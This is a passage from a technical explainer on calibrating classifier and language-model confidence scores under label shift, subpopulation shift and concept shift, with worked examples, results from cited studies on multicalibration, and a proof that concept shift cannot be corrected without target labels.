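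With several classes, the method uses a confusion matrix, a table of how often each predicted class occurs with each true class. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) describes a 2018 version by Lipton and colleagues, which multiplies the inverse of this matrix by the shares of predicted classes in the target to get the class weights. Sampling noise can make some weights negative, and the method sets these to zero. A later version by Azizzadenesheli and colleagues adds a penalty that makes the estimates more stable.

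### The expectation-maximisation method

A threshold ignores how far above or below it each score lies. Saerens and colleagues proposed a method in 2002 that uses the full probabilities. It starts with a calibrated source probability pᵢ for each of N unlabelled target answers, and proceeds as follows:

1. Set the estimate π to the source base rate π_source.
2. Correct every probability as if π were the true new base rate: qᵢ = (π/π_source)·pᵢ / [(π/π_source)·pᵢ + ((1−π)/(1−π_source))·(1−pᵢ)].
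3. Replace π with the average of the corrected probabilities, (1/N)·Σqᵢ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until π stops changing.

In the example with two scores, 38% of target answers have a source probability of 0.7 and 62% have one of 0.3. The first average is 0.38 × 0.7 + 0.62 × 0.3 = 0.452. Using 0.452 as the base rate lowers the two probabilities to 0.66 and 0.26, and their average is 0.41. The next round gives 0.38. After a few dozen rounds the estimate settles at 0.20, where the corrected probabilities are 0.37 and 0.10 and their average is also 0.20.

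The procedure finds the base rate that makes the observed target scores most likely. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood is

Σᵢ log[(π/π_source)·pᵢ + ((1−π)/(1−π_source))·(1−pᵢ)]

Each term is the logarithm of a linear function of π, so the sum is concave. Alexandari and colleagues use this to prove that the method cannot get stuck at a local maximum. Any standard optimiser for concave functions would also find the maximum, often in fewer steps.

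They also recommend setting π_source to the average calibrated probability on the source instead of the share of correct answers. Suppose the model is correct 70% of the time but the map's outputs average 0.75. If π_source is 0.70, the first round moves the estimate to 0.75 even when the target is identical to the source. If π_source is 0.75, the estimate stays at 0.75.

### Why the source probabilities must be calibrated

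The expectation-maximisation method treats pᵢ as the true chance of a correct answer in the source data, so errors in pᵢ distort the estimated base rate. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) show this in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* with a classifier that outputs only which side of zero an input lies on.

Here is their counterexample with correctness as Y and round numbers. In the source, half of all answers are right. A model gives a high score to 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so answers with the high score are right 80% of the time. In the target, the base rate is 20%, so 32% of answers get the high score. If the model reports 0.8 for the high score and 0.2 for the low one, the method returns the correct base rate of 0.20. If it is overconfident and reports 0.9 and 0.1, the method returns 0.275. If it is underconfident and reports 0.7 and 0.3, the method returns 0.05.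 When the model reports c and 1 − c, with c above 0.5, the error is

estimate − π_target = (1 − 2π_target)·(c − 0.8) / (2c − 1)

as long as the estimate stays between 0 and 1. The error grows with both the size of the shift and the miscalibration, and more unlabelled data cannot remove it. It also adds to the error that was already in the score. With the estimate of 0.275, the overconfident 0.9 becomes 0.77 in the target, where the true share is 0.5.

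With more than two classes, calibrating each class's probability separately isn't enough. Garg and colleagues construct a three-class case in which each class's probability is calibrated on its own, but the three probabilities are not calibrated jointly. The true target shares are 80%, 10% and 10%, and the method estimates them as about 83.5%, 8.0% and 8.4%.

Calibration also connects the two estimation methods. Measuring how many right and wrong answers pass a threshold amounts to calibrating with two bins, so the threshold method works with raw scores. But two bins discard most of the information in the scores. When Garg and colleagues used the same coarse calibration with the maximum-likelihood method, it performed about as well as the confusion-matrix method. With finer calibration, its mean squared error was two to ten times lower, depending on the size of the shift.

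Temperature scaling is also often too limited for this purpose. Alexandari and colleagues found that its average predicted probability for a class could differ from the true share of that class, even on new data from the source distribution. They therefore added a fitted constant for each class and called the result bias-corrected temperature scaling, which is the same as Platt scaling when there are two classes.

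They tested it on photographs of objects (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 10 and 100 classes) and on retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease. They changed the class shares by resampling, so label shift held by design. These are the median squared errors of the estimated class weights in some of the harder tests:

| Estimation method | Source calibration | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Retinal photographs |
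|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation-maximisation | None | 0.0080 | 1.72 | 0.057 |
| Expectation-maximisation | Temperature scaling | 0.0069 | 0.30 | 0.053 |
| Expectation-maximisation | Bias-corrected | 0.0002 | 0.12 | 0.010 |
| Confusion matrix with penalty | None | 0.0009 | 0.29 | 0.024 |
| Confusion matrix with penalty | Bias-corrected | 0.0009 | 0.24 | 0.022 |

Expectation-maximisation was clearly better than the confusion matrix when calibration was good, and clearly worse otherwise. Even with good calibration, the confusion matrix with the penalty had the lower error under mild shifts on CIFAR-100 with the largest samples. The table covers only the weights, not how well calibrated the corrected probabilities were.

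*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) presents a newer method that depends less on exact calibrated probabilities, because it counts only each input's most likely class. It starts with the target inputs on which the classifier is most confident and counts how often the classifier predicts each class among them. It then takes the remaining inputs from most to least confident, corrects each prediction with the current class shares, adds the most likely class to the count and updates the shares. Finally, it corrects all the predictions again with the resulting shares. In tests on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, it consistently did better than expectation-maximisation.

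The method assumes an accurate classifier that is highly confident on most inputs. Scores that estimate whether a language model's answers are correct may separate right answers from wrong ones much less well. In the example with two scores, the method would count every high-scoring answer as right and return 38% instead of 20%.

### How errors carry over to the target

Podkopaev and Ramdas give a guarantee for binned maps corrected with estimated weights. In each bin, the error in the target is at most

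2κ · (source error) + 2 · (largest weight error) / (smallest non-zero weight)

where κ is the largest weight divided by the smallest non-zero one. The errors in probability are summed over the classes. For a fall from 50% to 20%, the weights are 0.4 and 1.6, so κ is 4. The bound multiplies the source error by 8 and the weight error by 5.

The actual error is often much smaller than the bound. If the developer estimates a base rate of 0.23 instead of 0.20, both weights are off by 0.06, and the bound on the error in the probability of a right answer is 0.15, but the actual error never exceeds 0.045. An error in the source map matters most near the top of the scale. When k is 0.25, an error of one percentage point in the source map becomes about 0.6 points at a source probability of 0.5, 1.6 points at 0.8, and almost four points near 1. A developer should therefore check the source map especially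 carefully at high scores before applying a large downward correction.

In Podkopaev and Ramdas's two-class simulation, the corrected bins were close to perfectly calibrated. Estimated weights worked almost as well as the true ones.

A developer with some target labels could also discard the old map and fit a new one. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (Sun, Song and Hero, 2023) compares this with correcting the source map for the new base rate. It measures error as the average squared distance between a map's output and the target's true reliability curve. Reducing this error below a small number ε takes on the order of ε^(−3/2) target labels for a new binned map, but only on the order of 1/ε for the correction if source data are plentiful. Leaving constants aside, an ε of 0.0001 corresponds to a million labels for the new map and ten thousand for the correction. The correction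 needs fewer labels because it learns one number from the target instead of a whole curve.

They simulated a fall in the base rate from 50% to 10%, with 1,000 source labels and 100 target labels. The average squared distances were:

- 0.019 for the uncorrected source map;
- 0.051 for new bins fitted on the target labels;
- 0.026 for raw scores corrected only for the base rate;
- 0.0034 for the source map followed by the base-rate correction.

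These figures correspond to typical errors of about 14, 23, 16 and 6 percentage points. New bins were worse than no correction, mainly because 100 labels allowed only a few wide bins, which gave very different scores the same output. Platt scaling fits only two numbers, so it would probably have made better use of the labels.

In this simulation, Sun and colleagues took the new base rate from the target labels. They argue that the same 1/ε rate holds when the developer estimates the base rate from unlabelled target data.

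### Fitting a temperature without target labels

*LaSCal*, a method from 2024, uses class weights to estimate the calibration error in the target and then chooses the temperature that makes this estimate smallest. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, in *LaSCal*, estimate the true share of a class in each confidence bin as

(weight of the class × share of source examples that are in the bin and belong to the class) / (share of target examples that are in the bin)

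The two-score example shows why the correction needs no target labels. In the source, 35% of all answers are right and have the high score. Right answers have a weight of 0.4, so answers that are right and have the high score should make up 14% of the target. The high score occurs on 38% of target answers, and 0.14/0.38 is 0.37, the true share of right answers at that score.

Popordanoska and colleagues checked the estimates on images of lymph-node tissue with and without tumours. The source had five tumour-free images for every image with a tumour, and the target ratio went as low as one to four. The estimates stayed close to the errors measured with labels, but became noisier as the shift grew. With only 1,000 examples, the estimates were too high, and the researchers suggest about 4,000 for accuracy.

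They then tested the fitted temperatures on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in which the most common class had ten times as many source examples as the rarest. They also used the star ratings of Amazon reviews and photographs of wild animals from camera traps (iWildCam). In all four targets the classes were equally common. The table gives the calibration error summed over classes and multiplied by 100, averaged over four models:

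| Data | No correction | Temperature fitted on source | Expectation-maximisation with bias-corrected calibration | LaSCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.62 | 4.88 | 4.39 | 4.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.47 | 28.54 | 26.43 | 5.87 |
| Amazon reviews | 19.19 | 6.10 | 3.05 | 3.38 |
| iWildCam | 19.36 | 17.33 | 19.31 | 14.71 |

LaSCal always beat a temperature fitted on the source, but the older label-shift method had a lower average error than LaSCal on CIFAR-10 and the Amazon reviews. LaSCal's large gain on CIFAR-100 may be partly misleading. Popordanoska and colleagues note that its temperature there was much higher than those of related methods. With 100 classes, a very high temperature pushes every class probability towards 1%, which is also each class's share of a balanced target. Predictions can therefore have a low class-wise calibration error while containing little information about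 the individual image.

Using a single temperature never changes the most likely class, so accuracy stays the same. But with two classes, LaSCal's temperature, like any other, cannot change a predicted probability of 0.5.

### A known base rate does not determine the map

A developer may know the new base rate from another source and still not know the new map. The new probabilities must average to that base rate, but many maps meet this condition. Tasche studies this problem in credit risk, where a bank may have an estimate of how many current borrowers will default without knowing which ones.

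In the example with two scores, 38% of target answers have an old probability of 0.7, 62% have one of 0.3, and the base rate is 20%. Each of these maps gives an average of 0.20:

- The label-shift correction gives 0.37 and 0.10.
- Multiplying both old probabilities by 0.44 gives 0.31 and 0.13.
- Ignoring the score gives 0.20 and 0.20.

The third map would be correct if the score were no longer related to correctness. All three maps fit the same unlabelled scores and the same base rate, so these data cannot confirm that label shift has occurred.

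Multiplying the probabilities is simple, but it can produce values above 1. If label shift raised the base rate to 80%, the multiplier would be 1.46 and the old 0.7 would become 1.02. The usual remedy is to cap the result at 1, which treats some answers as certain. Tasche notes that the label-shift formula is popular in credit risk because it avoids this problem.

The label-shift formula can also give probabilities that don't average to the known base rate when the target scores do not fit label shift. Suppose the base rate is 20% but half of the target answers have the high score, instead of the 38% that label shift implies. The formula still gives 0.37 and 0.10, which average 0.23. Tasche describes an alternative called factorizable joint shift, in which the weight of an example is the product of one factor for its input and another for its label. This alternative also moves all log-odds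 by one constant, but the constant depends on the target scores as well as on the two base rates. In this example, the correction multiplies the odds by about 0.20 instead of 0.25, giving 0.32 and 0.08, which average 0.20.

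## Does a map fitted on a mixture hold when the mixture changes?

A map fitted on a mixture of groups can fail when their proportions change, even if nothing changes within any group. At each score, the map averages over the groups, weighted by their shares of the source data at that score. It can be too low for one group and too high for another, with the errors cancelling in the source data as a whole. When the proportions change, the errors may no longer cancel. The map still holds if all groups have the same reliability curve. Otherwise the developer has to correct the groups separately, which requires knowing what they are.

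### How group errors cancel

Let r_g(s) be the reliability curve within group g, a_g the group's share of all answers, and p_g(s) how often answers in the group get the score s. The pooled curve is

r(s) = Σ_g q_g(s)·r_g(s), where q_g(s) = a_g·p_g(s) / Σ_h a_h·p_h(s)

The weight q_g(s) is group g's share of the answers with score s, which can differ greatly from its overall share a_g. Subpopulation shift changes a_g but leaves r_g and p_g unchanged.

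The homework assistant's share of Portuguese questions rises from half in the trial to nine in ten after launch. Suppose it gives a score of 0.8 to 30% of its English answers and 10% of its Portuguese ones, and that 85% of those English answers and 65% of those Portuguese answers are right. In the trial, three quarters of the answers with this score are English, so their accuracy is 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.65 = 0.80 and the score looks perfectly calibrated. After launch, only one quarter are English, and accuracy falls to 0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.65 = 0.70. This drop is the covariance effect from covariate shift, with groups in place of single inputs.

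The pooled value always lies between the lowest and highest group values. With labelled source data for each language, the developer can therefore calculate the largest possible error in advance. Whatever the new proportions, a stated 0.8 overstates accuracy by at most 15 points and understates it by at most 5. This limit no longer holds if the target contains a third language or if accuracy changes within a language.

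In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) found such cancelling errors in LLaMA-65B, an open model from 2023. The model was well calibrated overall on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, but its calibration error was higher on most individual subjects than on the whole test. Some of that gap may be noise, because binned estimates of calibration error tend to be too high when a subject has few questions. But they found the same pattern with larger samples on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

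They also fitted a single correction on all the questions together and tested it on 2,000 new mixtures of subjects or text types. For PaLM2-Large, a Google model, the correction lowered the average calibration error on XNLI from 0.059 to 0.049 but raised it on MMLU from 0.063 to 0.082.

### Recorded, inferred and hidden groups

If the developer records each answer's group, the simplest remedy is to fit one map per group. In the example, the English map turns 0.8 into 0.85 and the Portuguese map turns it into 0.65, and both stay correct when the proportions change. The developer could also keep a single map and recompute the average with the new shares. That gives 0.70, which is correct for the new mixture as a whole but too low for English and too high for Portuguese.

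Fitting a separate map for each group requires labels from every group. A thousand labels spread evenly over 40 groups is only 25 per group. An accuracy of 80% measured on 25 answers has a standard error of 8 points, even before those answers are split by confidence score.

If nobody records the group but the input reveals it, as with language, a change in the mixture is a covariate shift. Each question's importance weight is its group's new share divided by the group's old share, which here is 0.2 for English and 1.8 for Portuguese. The developer can find these weights by counting the unlabelled target questions in each language.

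Li and colleagues automated this kind of inference. They trained a small language model to read 20 unlabelled questions from a new mixture and predict a larger model's accuracy above each confidence threshold. The training data were 20,000 labelled artificial mixtures, such as 80% biology and 20% history. For PaLM2-Large on MMLU, calibration error was 16% lower than with temperature scaling. The method works only if the questions contain enough information to predict where the larger model makes mistakes.

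A group can also be hidden and still affect whether an answer is right. For any input x,

P(Y=1 | x) = Σ_g P(g | x)·P(Y=1 | x, g)

If P(Y|X, group) is the same for every group, the group adds no information about Y once X is known. Changing the group proportions then leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, even if X only weakly indicates the group. If P(Y|X, group) differs between groups, changing the proportions can change P(Y|X), and the result looks like concept shift.

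The earlier question about the legal drinking age is an example. Suppose a model answers "21" with a score of 0.8, and 80% of the people who ask are in the United States and 20% are in Germany. The answer is right only for the people in the United States, so the score is calibrated. If the proportions reverse, the same answer is right 20% of the time. The question, answer and score stay the same, so the change is not detectable from unlabelled text, and any correction based on the text is the same for both countries.

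Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, translated 44 such questions, including this one, into 12 languages and collected the correct answers for 49 places. They asked 32 models the questions without naming a country. In languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of responses, although it was correct in only 26% of cases. The 50% is not an error rate, because many of those responses also gave a local answer. The study did not measure confidence, but its results suggest that a model's accuracy on these questions depends on where its users live.

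Many questions besides the legal drinking age have answers that depend on the jurisdiction. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual evaluation, has a category for such questions, with examples including tax thresholds, speed limits, prescription rules and school grades. A question belongs in the category if people in several regions could ask it and need different answers. A developer could use this test to find risky questions and then add the user's country to the input. The same question from users in different countries would then produce different inputs, and a change in the user base would become a covariate shift.

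### Multicalibration and the patching algorithm

Separate maps stop working when groups overlap. A question about medical regulation belongs to both medicine and law, and the two maps may give it different probabilities. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) to obtain one probability that works for all the groups at once. A predictor f is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if, for every group g and every output v,

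P(Y=1 | f(X)=v, X in g) = v

In practice, the two sides only have to be approximately equal. The predictor f uses group memberships as well as the score, so unlike an ordinary calibration map, it can assign different probabilities to two answers with the same score.

The standard algorithm starts from the existing scores and patches them:

1. For every group and every current output v, find the true share u of right answers among the group's members with that output.
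2. Multiply (v − u)² by the share of all answers that fall in this cell, and choose the cell with the largest result.
3. Replace v with u for the answers in that cell.
4. Repeat until the remaining error in every group is below a chosen tolerance.

Suppose 300 answers have a score of 0.8. A hundred concern only medicine and are right 60% of the time, a hundred concern only law and are right 90% of the time, and a hundred concern both and are right 75% of the time. The medicine group, which includes the answers that concern both, is right 67.5% of the time and has the largest error, so the algorithm first changes its 200 scores to 0.675. The only law answers still at 0.8 are the purely legal ones, and the second patch raises them to 0.9. The third patch raises the answers that concern both subjects from 0.675 to 0.75. The purely medical answers are still too high at 0.675, so the fourth patch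 lowers them to 0.6.

Each patch lowers the Brier score on the fitting data by exactly the quantity in step 2, so the algorithm cannot cycle. Practical versions also round the outputs to limit the number of cells, and stop early to avoid fitting noise.

### Which changes in the mixture are safe

A multicalibrated predictor stays calibrated under every covariate shift whose importance weight is a weighted sum of group memberships. Write the weight as w(x) = Σ_g b_g·1{x in g}, where 1{...} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For any output v,

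E_target[1{f(X)=v}·(Y − v)]

= E_source[w(X)·1{f(X)=v}·(Y − v)]

= Σ_g b_g·E_source[1{X in g, f(X)=v}·(Y − v)]

The first step is the importance-weighting identity, which assumes overlap and an unchanged P(Y|X). Every term in the last line is zero because f is calibrated within each group in the source, so the target error at v is also zero. For the homework assistant, the b_g are 0.2 and 1.8, but the developer doesn't need to know them. The same predictor works for any other proportions of English and Portuguese.

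*Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) established this link for a simpler task, estimating the average outcome in a target population. A medical researcher might have labelled data from one hospital and want averages for many others. The usual method estimates new importance weights for each hospital. Kim and colleagues proved that a single predictor fitted at the first hospital can give estimates about as accurate as those from the best weights in a chosen class. Their theorem needs only multiaccuracy, which requires the average error in each group to be close to zero. This is enough to estimate the target average accurately, but it doesn't guarantee calibration at every output because the error is averaged across outputs. *HappyMap* (2023) extends the approach from averages to prediction and uncertainty estimates in unseen targets.

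Real importance weights rarely match a combination of the chosen groups exactly. For this case, *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) proves that the calibration error in the target is at most the source tolerance plus a constant times the distance between the true weight and the nearest weight the groups can represent. The guarantee therefore weakens gradually as the shift moves away from those groups. For example, if the groups are languages but the target has longer questions in every language, no combination of language groups reproduces the weight, and the bound can be too large to be useful.

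Even a shift that the groups represent exactly can magnify errors. If the target consists entirely of a group that made up 2% of the source, the bound on the error is 50 times the source tolerance.

Ye and Li use boosting instead of a fixed list. Boosting repeatedly fits a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to the remaining errors and uses it to correct the predictor. The final guarantee covers sums of all the corrections the method could have made, and these sums can be much more varied than single trees. In their simulations, trees reduced group errors far more than constant corrections that ignored the groups. But dividing the data into many small cells could slightly raise the overall squared error, so the stopping point mattered.

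### Groups based on the model's reasoning

Errors can also cancel within a topic, which is the obvious way to group questions. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found this with Qwen3-8B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They gave the model each question with the answer it had given and asked whether that answer was correct. The confidence score was the probability of "True" divided by the total probability of "True" and "False".

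They first multicalibrated these scores over topics. Among new MMLU questions on computer security, answers with a corrected confidence of 70–80% looked well calibrated, with an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. They then separated out the answers for which the model's reasoning had treated at least two options as plausible. Those answers were right 50.0% of the time and the other 53 were right 90.6% of the time, though the two groups had similar average confidence (75.6% and 76.4%).

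Judging by the percentages, the first group had 34 answers, so its accuracy is uncertain by about 9 points either way. The 41-point gap is far larger than chance would normally produce, but Fedorova and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so a typical gap is probably smaller. If harder questions raised the share of answers with several plausible options from 39% to 80%, accuracy in this range would fall to about 58%, even though every question would still be about computer security.

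Fedorova and colleagues defined ten groups of this kind. Another model, Gemma4-31B, read only the reasoning and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, corrected an earlier claim or checked a step independently. The groups only have to be related to the errors of the model that wrote the reasoning, so the reasoning doesn't have to be a faithful account of how that model reached its answer.

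The tests were MMLU, a harder version, MMLU-Pro, and two short-answer factual question sets, TriviaQA and PopQA. When the source and target came from the same test, adding reasoning groups to topic groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0%. The result depended on which model labelled the reasoning. When the much smaller Qwen3-4B did the labelling, reasoning groups alone were about as good as topic groups on three tests and worse on PopQA, but adding them to topic groups still helped on all four.

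Fedorova and colleagues then fitted each predictor on one test and used it unchanged on the other three. These are the Brier scores for all twelve transfers:

| Fitted on | Used on | No correction | One map for all | Topic groups | Reasoning groups | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.118 | 0.119 |
| TriviaQA | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.195 | 0.185 | 0.128 | 0.130 |
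| PopQA | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.439 | 0.432 | 0.240 | 0.269 |
| MMLU | MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.187 | 0.171 | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.255 | 0.246 | 0.164 | 0.168 |
| PopQA | MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.461 | 0.459 | 0.323 | 0.337 |
| MMLU | TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.259 | 0.272 | 0.184 | 0.190 |
| MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.247 | 0.245 | 0.174 | 0.176 |
| PopQA | TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.319 | 0.271 | 0.208 | 0.212 |
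| MMLU | PopQA | 0.382 | 0.464 | 0.468 | 0.245 | 0.259 |
| MMLU-Pro | PopQA | 0.382 | 0.437 | 0.366 | 0.203 | 0.204 |
| TriviaQA | PopQA | 0.382 | 0.242 | 0.220 | 0.159 | 0.169 |

The single map, fitted by binning, was worse than no correction in five of the twelve transfers. Reasoning groups beat topic groups in every transfer, by 0.02 to 0.22. Within a single test, their advantage was only 0.01 to 0.02, and on PopQA the topic groups did better, so the extra information in the reasoning can't explain all of their advantage in transfer. Fedorova and colleagues suggest that topics from one test don't describe another test's questions well, while "expresses uncertainty" means the same thing in every test. Adding topics to the reasoning groups usually made transfer slightly worse.

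Raw scores are a weak baseline because they were badly calibrated. A stricter baseline gives every answer the target's overall accuracy as its confidence, which produces a Brier score of 0.139 on MMLU, 0.186 on MMLU-Pro, 0.236 on TriviaQA and 0.166 on PopQA. The single map never beat this baseline, while topic groups beat it once and reasoning groups beat it eight times. The comparison is demanding because a developer would need target labels or a good estimate to know the overall accuracy. The failures involved PopQA, where Qwen3-8B was right only 21% of the time, compared with 83% on MMLU. Multiple-choice questions and short-answer questions about obscure facts probably differ in more than their proportions of the ten reasoning groups, and accuracy within those groups may also change.

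### Groups defined by the outcome

*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to changes in P(Y|X) by letting each grouping function h(x, y) depend on the outcome as well as the input. The collection of these functions must contain the ratio P_target(x, y) / P_source(x, y) for every target the developer wants to cover. If a predictor is multicalibrated for this collection with a squared error of at most α, recalibrating its outputs can lower the Brier score in any of those targets by at most 2√α, which is 0.02 when α is 0.0001.

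The guarantee assumes that the developer knows in advance every way in which correctness might change. Wu and colleagues prove that the guarantee is essentially equivalent to invariance, which requires the predictor's outputs to mean the same thing in every environment. To cover a group such as the user's country, the developer would need source labels that record the country, even if the finished predictor doesn't take it as an input.

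A useful predictor of this kind may not exist. When groups depend only on inputs, the true probability P(Y=1|X) always satisfies multicalibration. But if the grouping functions include h(x, y) = y, the predictor would have to assign 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one, which is impossible when the same input can have either outcome.

Even when an invariant predictor exists, it may have to discard information. Suppose the answer "21" is right only for American users, and the answer to an equally common question is right only for German users. A predictor that gives both answers a confidence of 0.5 is calibrated in either country, because exactly one of the two is right in each. But a user can't tell from those scores which answer to trust.

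### The cost in labels

Multicalibration requires more labels when the developer wants higher accuracy or protection for smaller groups. Okoroafor (2026) reports in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* that multicalibration over a finite list of groups requires about 1/ε³ labelled examples for a total error of ε. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is 8,000 labels for an error of 0.05 and a million for 0.01.

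For very large collections, such as all small decision trees over the input's features, the number of examples needed also depends on the collection's VC dimension d, a measure of its complexity. An algorithm that searches the collection efficiently needs about d/ε³ examples, while one with unlimited computing time needs about 1/ε³ + d/ε². With d = 20 and an error ε of 0.05, these are about 160,000 and 16,000 examples.

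These errors are averages over the whole population, so they can hide a large error in a small group. If the average error is 0.01, a group that makes up 2% of the answers could still be off by 50 percentage points. A developer who expects that group to make up most of the target data should collect extra labels for it before fitting the map.

The developer must also choose the groups before knowing the target. Listing many groups does not always help, because each group needs enough labels, and Fedorova and colleagues construct a case in which adding a group makes the final predictor less accurate. The patching algorithm picks the patch with the largest immediate improvement, so it can assign the same output to inputs that a different sequence of patches would have distinguished.

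## Why can no method repair concept shift without target labels?

Under concept shift, the chance that a given answer is right changes, and unlabelled target data don't show by how much. Two target datasets can contain the same questions, answers and scores and still need different calibration maps. A method without target labels returns the same map for both, so that map is wrong for at least one.

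Label shift also changes P(Y|X), but developers can repair it without target labels because P(X|Y) stays fixed. The impossibility result applies when no such assumption restricts how P(Y|X) can change.

### How concept shift arises in language models

Facts can change after someone has written the answer key. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared the keys of five factuality tests with current information from the web, using only questions whose answers change over time. By July 2025, between 24% (Natural Questions) and 64% (BoolQ) of the keys' answers were out of date. One key still gave China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it. On 17% to 24% of these questions, depending on the test, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer and was marked wrong under the old key. Some of the mismatches are probably search errors, because human reviewers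 accepted only about 90% of the automatically retrieved answers in a sample.

A map fitted with the old key treats "China" as right and "India" as wrong. For today's users the reverse is true, but the question, answers and scores are the same. Adding the date to the input would not solve the problem. P(Y|X) could then stay fixed, because each answer would be right or wrong as of a given day, but the source contains no inputs with later dates, so the overlap condition would fail.

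The grading rule can also change while the facts stay the same. Afrin and Shihab graded 40 summaries by their word overlap with a reference summary and used a small language model to grade borderline cases. When they applied a strict overlap cut-off instead, the new grades matched the old ones on only 32.5% of the summaries.

A less obvious change is from labels that record the majority opinion to labels that record one person's opinion. Suppose 60 of 100 people say that one sentence follows from another. The answer "it follows" is certain to be right if the answer key records the majority opinion, but has only a 0.6 probability of being right if one of those people, chosen at random, grades it.

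*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* tests how well temperature scaling handles this difference. Its author, Wisdom Dogah, used photographs with about 51 human labels each (CIFAR-10H) and sentence pairs with 100 human judgements each (ChaosNLI). For each of nine combinations of model and data, Dogah fitted one temperature on held-out data with majority labels. Dogah fitted a second on half of the human-labelled items, minimising the Brier score against the share of people who chose each label, and compared the two temperatures on the other half.

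The table shows results for sentence pairs from two older collections, SNLI and MNLI. The Brier scores measure the distance from the human shares, summed over the three labels. The calibration errors are measured against majority labels.

| Pairs from | Model | Brier, majority temperature | Brier, human-share temperature | Calibration error, majority temperature | Calibration error, human-share temperature |
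|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | DistilBERT | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.130 |
| SNLI | BERT-base | 0.206 | 0.156 | 0.108 | 0.099 |
| SNLI | BERT-large | 0.318 | 0.265 | 0.155 | 0.060 |
| MNLI | DistilBERT | 0.302 | 0.169 | 0.241 | 0.041 |
| MNLI | BERT-base | 0.284 | 0.165 | 0.204 | 0.054 |
| MNLI | BERT-large | 0.232 | 0.158 | 0.149 | 0.054 |

The majority temperature had the worse Brier score in all nine cases. The average gap was 0.079 for sentence pairs and 0.003 for photographs, where people disagree less. The human-share temperature was about 1.3 times the majority temperature for photographs and 2.2 to 3.5 times for sentence pairs. Isotonic regression also showed a gap in every case, so the limited flexibility of temperature scaling is not the only cause.

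However, Dogah fitted the two temperatures on different items as well as under different grading rules, and the ChaosNLI items are unusually ambiguous. In five of the six rows, the human-share temperature gave better calibration even against majority labels. If only the grading rule had changed, the majority temperature should normally have done better on that measure. The gap due to grading alone is therefore probably smaller than 0.079.

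Replacing the model that produces the score has a similar effect on a calibration map, although it need not change P(Y|X). Each answer's correctness stays the same, but its score changes, so the old map no longer applies. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored the same answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with that model and with its base model, the version before instruction training. On TriviaQA, the calibration error was 0.173 with the instruct model's probabilities and 0.031 with the base model's.

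When the shift comes from replacing the scoring model, a developer can repair the calibration map without new labels by running the new model on the old labelled answers and refitting the map. If the new model also writes different answers, someone has to grade them, which is easy as long as the answer key is still correct.

### The proof

Afrin and Shihab prove the impossibility with two hypothetical targets. Suppose the developer knows the source distribution exactly, including its labels, and knows exactly how often each input and score occurs in the target, but has no target labels. For simplicity, let every target example be the same answer with the same score. The answer is right with probability 1/4 in target A and 3/4 in target B. This could happen if a quarter of the graders accept the answer in A and three quarters accept it in B.

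1. A and B differ only in Y, so the developer has identical data in both cases. Any procedure therefore returns the same probability q for both.
2. The calibration error is |q − 1/4| in A and |q − 3/4| in B.
3. The distance between 1/4 and 3/4 is 1/2, so the two errors add up to at least 1/2. At least one of them is therefore 1/4 or more.

The best choice is q = 1/2, which gives an error of 1/4 in both targets. Drawing q at random doesn't help, because the distribution of q is the same in A and B, so the expected errors still add up to at least 1/2. The source labels don't help either. Even if they show that the answer was right three quarters of the time in the source, under an unrestricted concept shift it could be right only one quarter of the time in the target.

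The argument extends to any range. Suppose the developer knows only that the true probability lies between a and b at every input. Let it be a everywhere in target A and b everywhere in target B. A procedure gives each input x the same probability f(x) in both, so

error_A + error_B = E|f(X) − a| + E|f(X) − b| ≥ b − a

The worst-case error is therefore at least (b − a)/2. Giving every answer the midpoint of a and b achieves this limit.

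The range can also differ between inputs. Calibration error is at least the difference between the average stated probability and the overall accuracy, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the averages but not in calibration error. If the overall accuracy could be anywhere from A_min to A_max, the worst-case error is at least (A_max − A_min)/2. For example, suppose 10% of an assistant's answers concern facts that may have changed completely, while the other 90% are as likely to be right as before. The overall accuracy could then be anywhere in a 10-point range, and no method without target labels can guarantee a calibration error below 5 points.

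Sometimes the best response to this uncertainty is to keep the old map. If accuracy at each score may have moved by up to 5 points in either direction, the old map has a worst-case error of 5 points, and no correction made without target labels can guarantee a smaller one.

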